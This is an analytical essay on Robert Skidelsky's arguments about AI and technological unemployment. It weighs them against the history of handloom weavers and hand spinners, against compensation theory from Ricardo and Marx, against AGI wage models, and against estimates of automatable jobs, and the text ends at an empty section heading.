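# Robert Skidelsky on AI and technological unemployment: who gains from automation

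## Skidelsky's question and the historical record behind it

Robert Skidelsky (1939–2026) was a British economic historian, best known for a three-volume biography of the economist John Maynard Keynes. He wrote two of the volumes while living in Keynes's old home, according to the Levy Institute's *In Memoriam*, and the biography won five prizes. He became a professor at the University of Warwick in 1978 and sat in the House of Lords from July 1991 until his death on 15 April 2026, first as a Conservative and from October 2001 as a crossbencher, a member who belongs to no party. In his last dozen years he kept returning to a question he had found in Keynes about what happens to people when machines can do their work.

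### Keynes's term and Skidelsky's two claims

Keynes named the problem in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), where he warned of a "new disease", technological unemployment, which arises when "our discovery of means of economising the use of labour" runs ahead of "the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". By this definition, it does not depend on a slump. In *Labour's Paradise Lost*, Skidelsky (2012) pointed out that Keynes distinguished it from unemployment caused by temporary economic breakdowns, which he tackled six years later in his *General Theory*.

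Keynes also called technological unemployment "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He thought inventions were arriving too fast to absorb. American factory output per head had risen 40 per cent between 1919 and 1925, and he expected farming to be next. But he did not promise that all the lost work would come back. He thought growth could satisfy people's absolute needs, meaning those they feel whatever their neighbours have. After that, people would want less work done and would share out what remained, perhaps in a fifteen-hour week. He considered the unemployment temporary because a society four to eight times richer would learn to live with less labour, an argument that assumes the wealth reaches everybody.

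Skidelsky's first claim was that machines may now take over work faster than new work appears. In *Humans and Machines* (July 2025), he wrote that people who lost jobs to machines in the past moved to jobs that had not yet been automated. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a human can, could take the new jobs as well. His second claim was that the gains may go to a few. He argued that Keynes had ignored distribution, and therefore power, and that there is "no automatic mechanism" to ensure that everyone shares the gains.

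Either claim could be true without the other. Everyone might have work while the owners of the machines take most of the proceeds, and a country with little work left could in principle still divide its income evenly. History bears on each claim differently.

He developed the argument in short pieces before writing a book on it. The first was a column on the Luddites in February 2014, which the World Economic Forum carried as *Death to machines?*. A lecture in Vienna in April 2018, *Will the population become redundant?*, gives the fullest version of the history. In 2019 he published a column, *The AI Road to Serfdom?*, and then a report, *How to achieve shorter working hours*, which Labour's shadow chancellor John McDonnell had commissioned. An essay, *Economic Possibilities for Ourselves*, followed that December. *The Machine Age* appeared in 2023, with an American edition, *Mindless*,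 in 2024. In a review for CEME, a British centre for the study of markets and ethics, Andrei Rogobete highlighted the book's warning that innovation threatens to rob ever more people of their livelihood and skills "and finally make them redundant". Yale University Press published *Keynes for Our Times* in 2026.

Skidelsky took the word "redundant" from David Ricardo, the economist who changed his mind about machinery in 1821. It describes a population whose labour nobody wants any longer. The usual reply is compensation theory, which holds that lower prices, higher profits or lower wages will raise the demand for labour until employers take the displaced workers back. Whether this happens depends largely on the type of invention. A process innovation allows an existing good to be made with less labour, while a product innovation is a new or better good that workers are needed to make. By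 2025 Skidelsky was calling himself a neo-Luddite, by which he meant that societies should restrain technological development and judge it by its human ends.

### The handloom weavers

The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke knitting frames and power looms. Their revolt peaked in 1811–12, and the authorities hanged or transported more than a hundred of them. In the 2014 column Skidelsky conceded that they "were wrong on many points", but he admired them for arguing "the case for skill against cheapness" and thought they had seen that falling pay would eventually hurt the businesses that sold to workers.

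His main example was the handloom weavers, who wove cotton at home and had first prospered because of spinning machines. Spinning a hundred pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early eighteenth century and about 300 by 1795, so mills produced plenty of cheap yarn and merchants competed for people to weave it. These machines complemented the weavers' labour, meaning they made it more valuable instead of replacing it, but the power loom later replaced the weavers.

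In the Vienna lecture, Skidelsky said that handloom weavers' pay fell from 23 shillings a week in 1800 to 6 shillings in 1830, and that 240,000 handloom jobs disappeared between 1829 and 1860. In a later column, *How to Prevent an AI Apocalypse* (2023), he put the loss at 250,000 jobs between 1820 and 1860.

The figures are fairly accurate. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, the MIT economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) re-examined the trade using Wood's 1910 wage series and Bythell's 1969 history. A shilling was twelve pence, so Wood's 75 pence for 1830 is 6 shillings and 3 pence, close to Skidelsky's 6 shillings. Wood has no figure for 1800, but 20 shillings in 1806 makes 23 a few years earlier quite plausible. The later start date fits the number of jobs better, since employment reached about 240,000 in 1820 and was still at that level in 1831.

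| | 1806 | 1820 | Early 1830s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom weaver's weekly pay | 20s 0d | 8s 3d | 6s 3d (1830) |
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 | about 240,000 (1831) |
| Power looms in Britain | almost none | 14,150 | at least 100,000 (1833) |

Handloom weavers' pay fell mostly before power looms were widespread, so machines alone may not explain the fall. More than four-fifths of the drop between 1806 and 1830 had happened by 1820, when there was one power loom for every seventeen handloom weavers and power looms were only beginning to outpace a good handworker. The Luddite revolt came even earlier, and Britain had just 2,400 power looms in 1813. Acemoglu and Johnson treat automation as the cause of the collapse in pay, and competition from even a few factories may have pulled down the price of cloth. But the trade was easy to enter and took on some 56,000 more people while pay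 was falling, so overcrowding must have caused some of the decline. Skidelsky reported the view of historians that the Luddites were victims of a temporary squeeze between rising prices and falling wages.

At first, the weavers kept their jobs but grew poor. An unemployment rate, which no one kept at the time, would have missed most of this decline. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly income would buy. The average across the four fell from 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–25.

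Many handloom weavers stayed in their trade, even though the economist Nassau Senior advised them to "get out of that branch of production" and a cotton factory hand earned about two shillings a week more than they did by 1820. Some historians attribute this to stubborn independence. Acemoglu and Johnson give more weight to the lack of other jobs, since power-loom factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820 and owners preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Weavers left in large numbers only once factory work of all kinds expanded in the cotton districts.

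### The same century, seen whole

Although Skidelsky cited the weavers, he accepted that machinery had made the country richer in the long run. In his Vienna lecture, he said that the population of Europe outside the Russian empire rose from 152 million in 1800 to 315 million in 1915, while real income rose substantially. He estimated that British income per head had grown from between £1,000 and £1,500 in 1820 to around £30,000 today. In the December 2019 essay, he wrote that "History is on the optimists' side" and that mechanisation had raised productivity and wages and reduced working hours, "albeit usually with a considerable lag".

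Skidelsky's explanation in the 2014 column was that machines had made goods cheaper, so wages bought more, and that higher output per worker let employers pay more, often under pressure from trade unions. Workers could also still do many things that machines could not. He added that the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers rather than owners of capital, had stayed constant throughout the industrial age. That is hard to reconcile with the wage evidence from the early decades, at least in cotton, where output per worker rose sharply and average real pay fell by about half between 1806 and 1820.

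Skidelsky's first qualification was emigration. He said in Vienna that about 40 million people left Europe for the New World between 1890 and 1915, and that without this outlet the continent "might well have experienced some population redundancy". But he gave no source for the figure, and emigration in the 1890s could not have relieved the labour market of the 1830s. Europe's population was also doubling, so many people would probably have left even without power looms. Emigration may well have kept European wages up, but the number of emigrants does not show how many had lost their work to a machine.

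Shorter hours are a better-founded qualification. The working week fell from 60–70 hours in the mid-nineteenth century to about 55 by 1914, and Skidelsky wrote in his report on working hours that hours in industrial countries had almost halved over 150 years. People therefore took some of the time that machines saved as leisure instead of doing other work, which he called "voluntary redundancy". Unions bargained for the reductions and parliaments legislated for them, and he insisted in the same report that hours had not fallen "spontaneously".

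The delay before wages rose matters most for Skidelsky's case. On the price index that Acemoglu and Johnson prefer, real wages across the British economy were largely flat from the end of the eighteenth century to 1820 and probably did not start rising until the 1830s. Other economic historians use a different index and get a more favorable result, though even they find little rise before well into the 1810s. Prosperity probably spread widely only after about 1850, when a weaver who was twenty in 1806 would have been in his sixties. Skidelsky emphasized this delay in *The Machine Age*, where, as a reviewer in The Spectator noted, he observed that the "transition" had historically taken up to a century.

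### How far one trade's fate reaches

The weavers were a small group relative to the whole economy. The economic historian Joyce Burnette's tabulation of the 1851 census shows about two million people in Britain working in agriculture, 1.3 million in domestic service, and nearly 450,000 in transport and communications. A trade of 240,000 could shrink away over thirty years without visibly affecting total employment. Acemoglu and Johnson find no mass unemployment in the period, when jobs were growing across a wide range of industries.

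The weavers' case is evidence that a skilled group can lose most of its income and never recover it while the country grows richer. That is closer to Skidelsky's second claim, and it cannot establish his first. The growth of national income is no evidence that anyone compensated the weavers, and many of those who gained in 1860 had not been born when the weavers' incomes fell. Politics also affected who gained. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and the law kept workers from bargaining together.

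Skidelsky did not use the larger case of hand spinning, which was probably the biggest source of work in Britain outside farming before the machines. The economic historian Ben Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* (2026), estimates that it occupied about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8 per cent of the population, nearly all of them women. Factory spinning eliminated this work within a few decades. Since no unemployment statistics exist, Schneider worked from more than 200 written sources, above all the replies of 1,563 parishes to the Poor Law Commission of 1834. Of these parishes, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women, and 14 per cent reported none. Schneider also traced parishes that the agricultural writer Arthur Young had described around 1770. Young had found work for women in all of them, but by the 1830s half reported little or irregular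 work.

This contradicts an older account, which Acemoglu and Johnson largely accept, in which the boom in weaving soon absorbed the displaced spinners. Both accounts may be right about different places. The weaving boom in Lancashire did not help a woman in a Suffolk village who had spun wool in the months without farm work. Schneider's evidence is limited, because parish officers' answers are not a labour survey and rural population growth would also have made work scarce. But several parishes named the loss of spinning without being asked about it. If Schneider is right, the claim that the Industrial Revolution brought no mass unemployment holds mainly for men, whose work left better records.

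Hand spinning therefore supports Skidelsky's first claim, whereas the weavers' case does not. For two generations, in much of the country, machines removed work faster than new work appeared. Schneider warns against generalising, because few technologies have affected so large an occupation or raised output per worker more than a hundredfold in seventy years. But Schneider and Vipond (2023) argue that the first Industrial Revolution may be the only precedent comparable in scale to what automation could now bring, which leaves anyone arguing from history with only one case.

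Even that precedent depended on other industries still needing workers, a condition Skidelsky drew attention to in his 2023 column with a remark about horses. Mechanisation eventually benefited human workers, but the number of horses fell sharply once trains and then motor vehicles could do the pulling, because there was no other work for them. The weavers' children, by contrast, could find work in the mills or on the railways.

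## Economic theory: does lost work come back?

Economists have argued for two centuries about whether a market economy creates new work by itself or whether the weavers' children were lucky to find it. Ricardo, the leading economist of his day, at first believed the market would create new work but later came to doubt it. Krugman (2025) opened a discussion of AI in *Technology and Jobs* with Ricardo's change of mind.

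### Ricardo changes his mind

Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, illustrated his earlier view with stockings. If a machine lets the same workers make four times as many stockings, but people want only twice as many, some workers must leave the trade. But the capital that employed them is "still in being", and its owner will want a return on it, so he will hire people to make something else. Ricardo thought buyers would always want something else, agreeing with Adam Smith that the stomach limits the desire for food but nothing limits the desire for comforts and ornaments.

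In his Vienna lecture, Skidelsky dated this passage to the first edition of 1817, but it comes from "On Machinery", a chapter Ricardo added to the third edition in 1821, where he described his old opinion to retract it. Piero Sraffa, who edited Ricardo's works, noted in his *Editor’s Intro to Principles of Political Economy* that neither earlier edition contained that opinion. Ricardo had mentioned it once in an essay on profits and had defended it in Parliament in 1819.

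The retraction rests on a numerical example. A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes on wages. In an ordinary year his workers produce £15,000 worth of food and other necessities, which covers their wages and leaves him a £2,000 profit. Then he has half of them build a machine worth £7,500 while the other half produce £7,500 worth of necessities, so he is as rich as before. But once he has taken his £2,000 profit, he has only £5,500 for the next year's wages, and the workers he can no longer pay are "redundant". If the machine and the smaller workforce still earn him £2,000 a year, he has no reason to care that total output has halved.

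John Barton, a little-known economist, had made the general point in a pamphlet of 1817. He argued that the demand for labour depends on circulating capital, roughly the money that pays wages, and that capitalists could just as well put their profits into machines. Skidelsky said that Barton heavily influenced the new chapter, and Ricardo quoted him there with approval. But when the economist J. R. McCulloch praised Barton's ideas in 1820, Ricardo still replied that machinery "never diminishes the demand for labour". He seems to have shifted that autumn, while making notes on a book by Malthus that quoted Barton. McCulloch, who had adopted Ricardo's old opinion by the time Ricardo abandoned it, complained bitterly about the new one.

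Ricardo's case is narrower than the word "redundant" suggests. Workers in his example suffer because total output falls, and he wrote that every class would gain if output held up. Falling output can hardly have ruined the handloom weavers, since their industry was producing more cloth every year. Ricardo also imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but real inventions arrived gradually, and new savings would soon rebuild the fund for wages. He opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home.

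### One hundred stocking makers

Later economists turned Ricardo's earlier view into compensation theory. In *The economic consequences of automation*, Skidelsky (2019) discussed the theory's three mechanisms in turn: reinvested profits, lower prices and lower wages.

In a simple example, a firm pays 100 workers £10 each to make 1,000 pairs of stockings, which sell for £1 a pair. A machine then doubles what each worker can make, and competition halves the price to 50p. The example ignores the cost of the machine and the yarn. If sales rise to 1,500 pairs, the firm needs 75 workers. Buyers now spend £750 on stockings instead of £1,000, and the £250 they save equals the wages of the 25 dismissed workers. If buyers spend that £250 on hats, hatters can afford to hire 25 people at the old wage. Everyone then has work again, and more stockings and hats are made.

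The number of jobs lost depends on how buyers respond to the lower price. If the firm had sold 2,000 pairs, nobody would have had to leave, and at 3,000 it would have needed 50 more workers. So Skidelsky went too far when he wrote that process innovation "only ever displaces jobs".

His argument about timing was stronger. Unless the dismissed workers have savings or poor relief, they stop spending their £250 on the day they leave. Other sellers gain £250 of trade from stocking buyers but lose £250 from the former stocking makers. Their total sales are unchanged, so they have no reason to hire anyone, even though the buyers have spent all they saved. Somebody has to pay the new wages before the new sales arrive. The stocking firm could do it, since it now needs £250 less for wages, or a bank could lend the money. If the firm has already spent the £250 on the machine, it can't use that money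 to hire anyone.

Marx concentrated on that last possibility in *The Theory of Compensation as Regards the Workpeople Displaced by Machinery*, a section of *Capital*. His carpet manufacturer dismisses 50 of 100 workers, who earn £30 each, and spends their £1,500 on machinery, which leaves no money to employ them. If the machinery had cost only £1,000, the other £500 would have employed about 16 of the 50. Mechanics get work building the machinery, but they are fewer than the workers it displaces, and the work lasts only until it is built. The dismissed workers also become "non-buyers", so people lose jobs in trades that have no new machines.

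Skidelsky reported that Marx denied any compensation, in the short run or the long. But Marx conceded that machinery could increase employment in other industries. He argued that this required new capital, and that the displaced workers mostly ended up in overcrowded, badly paid trades, if they found anything. In *Theories of Surplus Value*, he gave the example of ten men who turn a corn mill until wind or water replaces them. Those ten may starve, while ten members of the next generation who would have turned the mill go into other work. Wages eventually rose, contrary to his forecast of deepening poverty, but his account of workers displaced before that rise fits the weavers well.

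Skidelsky sided with Keynesian economists, who expect the fall in spending to come before the fall in prices and to outweigh it. In a 2024 interview with the Ugandan magazine The Independent, he said that capitalist economies suffer from a chronic shortage of demand. But a government could replace the missing £250, and he wanted governments to do so. This objection is therefore mainly an argument for managing demand, and it would apply to any large loss of jobs, whatever the cause.

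Skidelsky also argued that a series of temporary job losses could add up to long-term unemployment. If 25 people lose their jobs every year and each takes four years to find another, about 100 will be out of work at any time, though none of them permanently. But unemployment would stay at that level, and would keep rising only if machines displaced people ever faster or those people took ever longer to find work.

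Now suppose the firm has no serious competitor. It keeps the price at £1, sells 1,000 pairs as before, and needs only 50 workers. Buyers save nothing, and the £500 that the other 50 workers used to earn becomes profit. Whether those 50 find other work depends on how the owner uses the profit. A new factory might employ them all, but buying land would only pass the money to the seller. Ricardo observed that a rich man employs more people if he spends his income on servants than if he spends it on furniture, and Marx found 1,208,648 servants in the 1861 census of England and Wales, more than the textile factories and metal industries employed together. Skidelsky imagined a similar future, in which most people serve a few rich owners for minimal pay. Weak competition need not keep people out of work, but it means the gain goes to the owner instead of to buyers.

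Lower wages could bring work back even without lower prices or new investment. In the 2014 column that the World Economic Forum carried, Skidelsky supposed that a machine costing $5 an hour could do the work of someone earning $10. Employers would replace workers until pay fell to $5, and pay would fall further, towards zero, as machines improved. People can keep their jobs this way and still become poor, as the handloom weavers did. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), John Hicks argued that high wages give firms a reason to develop ways of saving labour. If Hicks was right, falling pay should slow automation, but only as long as workers can afford to work for less than the machine costs.

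All of this assumes that buyers want something else. Product innovation helps by giving them a reason to spend the £250, although a new good may also put the makers of an older one out of work. Skidelsky objected that compensation theory takes human wants to be limitless. Yet in 2025 he listed insatiable wants, inflamed by advertising and by seeing what other people own, among the reasons why working hours had not fallen as Keynes expected. If that is so, buyers will find a use for the £250, and a lack of wants does not explain why the stocking makers are idle. His objection seems to me more ethical than economic, because he disliked a future of endless consumption.

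### Working alongside the machine

More recent optimists put less weight on spending and more on how machines complement workers. They argue that automation takes over parts of a job and makes the rest more valuable, so workers need training to move into the parts that remain. When Skidelsky was writing, their favourite example was chess, where a strong player with a good computer could beat the best computer playing alone.

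The stocking makers show that higher output per worker is not enough to raise pay. The 75 who stay produce twice as much, but they still earn £10 because any of the 25 without work could replace them. A machine raises a worker's pay when the worker contributes something scarce.

Skidelsky doubted that most people could go on doing so. He saw no reason why human mental ability should grow as fast as that of machines, and expected a minority to keep up while a substantial fraction fell behind. People waiting to retrain would also compete for the remaining unskilled work and push down its pay. In his December 2019 essay, he added that retraining a workforce would "inevitably" take longer than automating the economy.

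That last claim depends on how fast AI spreads, which he did not establish. Power looms took about forty years to eliminate handloom weaving, long enough for a trade to shrink as older workers retire and younger ones choose other work. Retraining would not keep up if AI spread through an occupation in a few years.

Retraining may also address the wrong problem. Susskind (2026), in *Work, Out of Reach*, distinguishes structural technological unemployment, where there are too few jobs, from frictional technological unemployment, where jobs exist but people cannot or will not take them. They may lack the skills, live in the wrong place, or refuse jobs that conflict with their idea of who they are. Retraining can remedy only the lack of skills. Susskind expects frictional unemployment to matter most for now and in the medium run. Susskind (2025) accepts that machines have so far tended to help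 human work more than replace it, and calls this period the Age of Labour.

### When machines can do the new jobs too

Skidelsky's most powerful argument was his 2025 point that AGI could take the new jobs as well. Suppose every step of compensation works and the hatters receive their extra £250. They can hire 25 people, or they can buy machines that do the same work for less. The spending comes back and the jobs do not. Christopher Pissarides and Jacques Bughin, whom Skidelsky quoted on the other side in 2019, argued that automation raises productivity, growth and consumer spending, and so the demand for labour. The final step holds only if people are still needed to make what consumers buy. (Hats are physical objects, so here AGI would also need capable robots.)

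In a 2018 model, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treated production as a collection of tasks. Automation moves some tasks from people to machines, which reduces the demand for labour, but it also makes production cheaper, which increases the demand for the tasks that people still do. If the cost saving is small, wages can fall. In the long run, the creation of new tasks that people do better than machines restores labour's position. Keynes defined technological unemployment in terms of the same contest between automation and new tasks.

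Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, question how new the new tasks are. They break jobs down into small mental operations. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, defines a goal, drafts text, reads the result and decides whether to try again. People did all of these things long before the job existed. A machine that can do each operation can do the new job as soon as it is created.

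In their model, operations differ in how much computing power a machine needs to perform them, and machines take over the easy ones first. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of machinery and L the amount of labour, measured so that a unit of either does the same work in an automated task. Labour stays scarce, and earns more than a machine, as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ).

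Labour stays scarce only while there is more machinery per automated task than labour per human task. Korinek and Suh start with machines doing 61 per cent of tasks and 4.6 units of machinery for each unit of labour. If nobody built any more machines, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do 82 per cent of tasks. On their figures, the wage would by then have fallen from about 1.4 to 0.5, although people would still be doing nearly a fifth of the tasks.

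Investment can prevent this, since more machinery makes the remaining human work scarcer relative to machinery. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation, and Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2 per cent a year |
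| Baseline AGI | Complete in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Complete in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A rapid burst, then slow progress on many hard tasks | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

If hard tasks never run out, faster automation is good for workers up to a point. In the simulations, wages grow fastest when machines take over 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and above 18 per cent they do not grow at all in the long run. These figures illustrate the model and are not a forecast. The results also change with the assumptions. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, labour eventually stops being scarce even under business as usual. If machines speed up research, rising productivity lifts wages too. Korinek and Suh also find that slowing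 automation on the way to AGI could benefit workers considerably, but with a growing loss of output. Skidelsky also wanted to slow automation, but said much less about the lost output.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) sounds more cheerful. It argues that human work keeps some value even when AGI can do everything, because computing power remains limited and a person who does a job frees some of it for other uses. Wages settle at or below the cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker. Some work, perhaps in hospitality or live performance, may never be worth automating. Total wages do not fall below their level before AGI, because workers could otherwise do better by setting up a zone without AGI and producing as before. But pay stops rising with output, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

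The two models seem to conflict on whether AGI makes workers poorer, but they use different starting points. Restrepo's guarantee compares wages under AGI with wages in an economy that has no computing power. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers would earn 0.5 without any machines, the same as they earn after the collapse. They lose the premium they earned while machines could do some of the work and people were needed for the rest. Workers today earn that premium, so Restrepo's guarantee gives them little protection against a large pay cut. The guarantee also fails if land or energy is scarce, since a zone without AGI would have to compete for them. Restrepo also expects sudden losses for some workers if advances in software, rather than a shortage of computing power, set the pace.

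Both models let wages adjust until everyone has work, so automation can lower pay but cannot cause technological unemployment in Keynes's sense. Both also assume competitive markets and people who always want more output, so they cannot be used to test Skidelsky's objections about weak demand, monopoly and limited wants. They do support him on other points: pay can fall well before machines can do everything, new jobs protect workers only if machines cannot do those jobs too, and a growing economy may pay almost none of its income to labour.

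In September 2019, Skidelsky concluded that economic theory "does not provide a clear answer" about technology and employment in the long run. He thought the outcome would depend on the balance between product and process innovation, the state of demand, the degree of competition, and the relative power of capital and labour. The later models add two things to measure: how quickly machines are taking over the remaining tasks, and how many of those tasks are hard enough to remain with human workers.

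## Estimates of automatable jobs, and employment since

The best-known estimate is that machines could take over 47 per cent of American jobs. It comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), a working paper by an economist and a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, later published in a journal in 2017. Frey and Osborne began with Keynes's definition of technological unemployment, but their figure covers only the labour machines could save, not the new uses for it. They asked which of the jobs that existed in 2010 a machine might be able to do, and made "no attempt to forecast" how the mix of occupations would change.

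### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

They started with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks and skills in each occupation. After matching it to employment statistics, they had 702 occupations, which covered 97 per cent of American employment.

With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of these occupations by hand, choosing the ones they felt surest about. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought the best computer-controlled equipment of the day could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise.

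To extend those judgements to the other 632, they argued that engineers could already automate almost any task unless it involved one of three bottlenecks. The first was perception and manipulation, such as handling odd-shaped objects in a cluttered room. The others were creative intelligence and social intelligence. O*NET rates occupations on nine traits that correspond to these bottlenecks, including manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. Its manual dexterity scale places screwing in a light bulb near the bottom and open-heart surgery near the top.

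Frey and Osborne then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to predict the labels from the nine ratings, and used it to give every occupation a probability of automation between 0 and 1. They tested it a hundred times, each time training it on half of the 70 labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the rest. It scored 0.894 on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The labels therefore followed a consistent pattern, but Frey and Osborne acknowledged that nobody could know whether they were correct until machines were doing the jobs.

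Frey and Osborne counted an occupation as high risk if its probability of automation was above 0.7. This put 47 per cent of employment at high risk, with 19 per cent at medium risk and 33 per cent at low risk. Most workers in transport, office support and production were in the high-risk group, and low-paid occupations tended to have higher probabilities than well-paid ones. They wrote that machines might be able to do the high-risk jobs "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

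The paper's economic model does not predict mass unemployment either. It treats output Q as

Q = (L_S + C)^(1−β) × L_NS^β,

where L_S is labour in tasks that computers can do, C is computing, L_NS is labour in tasks that they cannot do, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Computing replaces the first kind of labour one for one. As it gets cheaper, workers move to the second kind, which becomes more productive. Everyone still has a job. In the Oxford Martin School's *Robot-proof* (2019), Frey expected painful transitions, but also steady demand for nurses, nursery teachers and fitness instructors.

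### Scoring workers instead of occupations

In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected to Frey and Osborne's estimates mainly because people with the same job title often do different tasks. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent chance of automation, but only 24 per cent of those clerks can do their job without group work or face-to-face contact. They gave shop assistants a 92 per cent chance, but only 4 per cent can do their job without either.

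Suppose an economy has 100 bookkeepers and 100 nurses. If bookkeeping as an occupation scores 98 per cent and nursing scores close to zero, all the bookkeepers, half the workforce, are at high risk. If each person is scored separately instead, the 24 bookkeepers who work alone might stay above the 70 per cent threshold, while the other 76, who spend part of the week with clients and colleagues, might fall to 60 per cent. The share at high risk would then drop from 50 to 12 per cent, with no change in what the machines can do.

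Arntz and her colleagues used an international survey in which workers reported their own tasks. They estimated how those tasks, along with education, pay and other characteristics, related to the Oxford scores in the United States, then used that relationship to predict each worker's score. With the same 70 per cent cut-off, 9 per cent of American jobs were at high risk. The average for 21 rich countries was also 9 per cent, with national figures ranging from 6 per cent in Korea to 12 per cent in Austria and Germany. An earlier study that applied the American occupation scores directly to Germany had arrived at 59 per cent.

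The lower figure is probably the better estimate of how many jobs a machine could take over almost entirely. But Arntz and her colleagues produced it by re-estimating the Oxford scores, so it relies on the same judgements, and it depends heavily on the cut-off. Contact with customers is also an unreliable sign that a job is safe. Cashiers deal with people face to face, as Frey and Osborne pointed out, but self-service tills had still replaced many of them.

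Actual job losses could be higher or lower than 9 per cent. In the bookkeeping example, if software does half the work of each of the 76 bookkeepers below the cut-off and the amount of bookkeeping stays the same, their employers need only 38 of them. Together with the 24 bookkeepers who worked alone, 62 out of 100 would lose their jobs, though the task-based count put only 24 at risk. But if cheaper bookkeeping brings in enough new business, the 76 may all keep their jobs. Arntz and colleagues gave similar reasons for not reading "at risk" as "lost": firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch tasks, and new technology creates demand for labour elsewhere.

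Britain's Office for National Statistics also used a task-based method. ONS (2019) examined the jobs of 20 million people in England and put 7.4 per cent of them, about 1.5 million, at high risk of having "some of their duties and tasks" automated. Waiters, shelf fillers and basic sales workers had the highest scores. Among employed people aged 20 to 24, 15.7 per cent were in high-risk jobs, against 1.3 per cent of those aged 35 to 39, mainly because young people often start out in shops and restaurants. The BBC's *Automation could replace 1.5 million jobs, says ONS* made the much stronger claim that these people were "at high risk of losing their jobs".

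### How Skidelsky used the figures

Skidelsky made the same mistake in his 2019 column on AI and serfdom, where he wrote that "estimates of job losses in the near future" ran from 9 to 47 per cent. Neither study estimated job losses or gave a date that would support "near future".

Skidelsky was more careful in his report on working hours, published the same year. He called the headlines about job losses alarmist and explained in a footnote that Frey and Osborne had looked at whole occupations while the ONS had looked at tasks. The footnote wrongly describes the range of estimates as covering "UK jobs", when the top figure is for the United States and the bottom one is for England alone. Still, he plainly understood the difference in method, and he did not rest his case on the larger number. He thought the new wave of automation had so far brought "few economic benefits or woes". Britain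 had only 71 robots for every 10,000 workers, too few to explain its long hours and low pay.

The estimate he discussed at greatest length came from the consultancy McKinsey. In a December 2017 column, which Social Europe carried as *Racing The Machine*, he called a new report by McKinsey's research arm "invaluable". According to the report, machines could in theory already do about half of the world's work, measured by time. By 2030 they might actually be doing up to 30 per cent of it, with a middle estimate of 23 per cent for the United States and 9 per cent for India. Between 400 million and 800 million people would have to change occupation. McKinsey expected full employment in the advanced economies by 2030 in all its scenarios, possibly after a period of higher unemployment and lower wages.

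Skidelsky accepted the estimates but disputed the assurance that new jobs would replace the lost ones. He argued that technology used to change slowly enough for new jobs to keep up, whereas now people invent and adopt it much faster. He also saw a dilemma for governments, because faster automation destroys more jobs but brings its benefits sooner. McKinsey wanted to keep up the pace of automation and spend heavily on training. Skidelsky objected that this assumed the gains would be shared and that a more efficient world would be better.

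Skidelsky's claim that displacement will be much faster this time is hard to reconcile with his description, in the same column, of McKinsey's rate of displacement as "not far out of line with previous periods". The decline of hand spinning in England also weakens his argument about speed, though it supports his wider case. New jobs did not keep up in the villages that lost the work, even though the change took decades, so a transition can go badly even when it is slow.

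By December 2019 Skidelsky was reading the same report more cautiously, citing its finding that machines could fully automate less than 5 per cent of occupations, although in 60 per cent of occupations they could do at least 30 per cent of the tasks. Many people saw the spread of insecure work as the first stage of mass redundancy. Skidelsky called this "premature", because robots were still too rare to have caused it and Western firms had mostly cut costs by moving work to countries with cheaper labour.

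### Eight million British workers

In the 2025 essay, Skidelsky reported a claim that AI could replace "up to eight million UK workers" within ten years, "perhaps sooner", but he did not name a source. The most likely source is the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a left-leaning think tank, which used almost the same words in the title of a 2024 press release, *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI*.

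IPPR examined 22,000 tasks that British workers do and counted a task as exposed if AI could help a person do it 50 per cent faster. Already available AI exposed 11 per cent of tasks. The share rose to 59 per cent in a second wave, in which firms connect AI to their databases and other software and let it carry out several steps by itself, such as placing orders. IPPR then considered three possible outcomes for each wave.

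| Outcome | First wave: jobs lost | First wave: gain in GDP | Second wave: jobs lost | Second wave: gain in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1.5 million | None | 7.9 million | None |
| Central case | 545,000 | 3.1% | 4.4 million | 6.3% |
| Best case | None | 4% | None | 13% |

Skidelsky's figure of eight million jobs comes from the worst of six scenarios, and IPPR's announcement does not mention the ten-year limit. A later IPPR release, *Overhaul worker rights to prevent AI-driven inequality*, says only that AI could "eventually" displace that many jobs. The British government dismissed the research as "hugely speculative", according to Fortune's *AI apocalypse could wipe out 8 million jobs in the U.K* (2024).

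IPPR's worst case also assumes what Skidelsky needed to prove, that compensation will fail. Employers replace 7.9 million people and national output does not grow, which can only happen if those people produce nothing of value elsewhere. IPPR made this assumption to see how bad things could get. That is reasonable for a think tank that wants ministers to prepare, but the result is not evidence for Skidelsky's claim. In the full report, *Transformed by AI* (2024), Jung and Srinivasa Desikan agreed with sceptics that AI had not yet significantly affected employment.

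### What happened to the high-risk jobs

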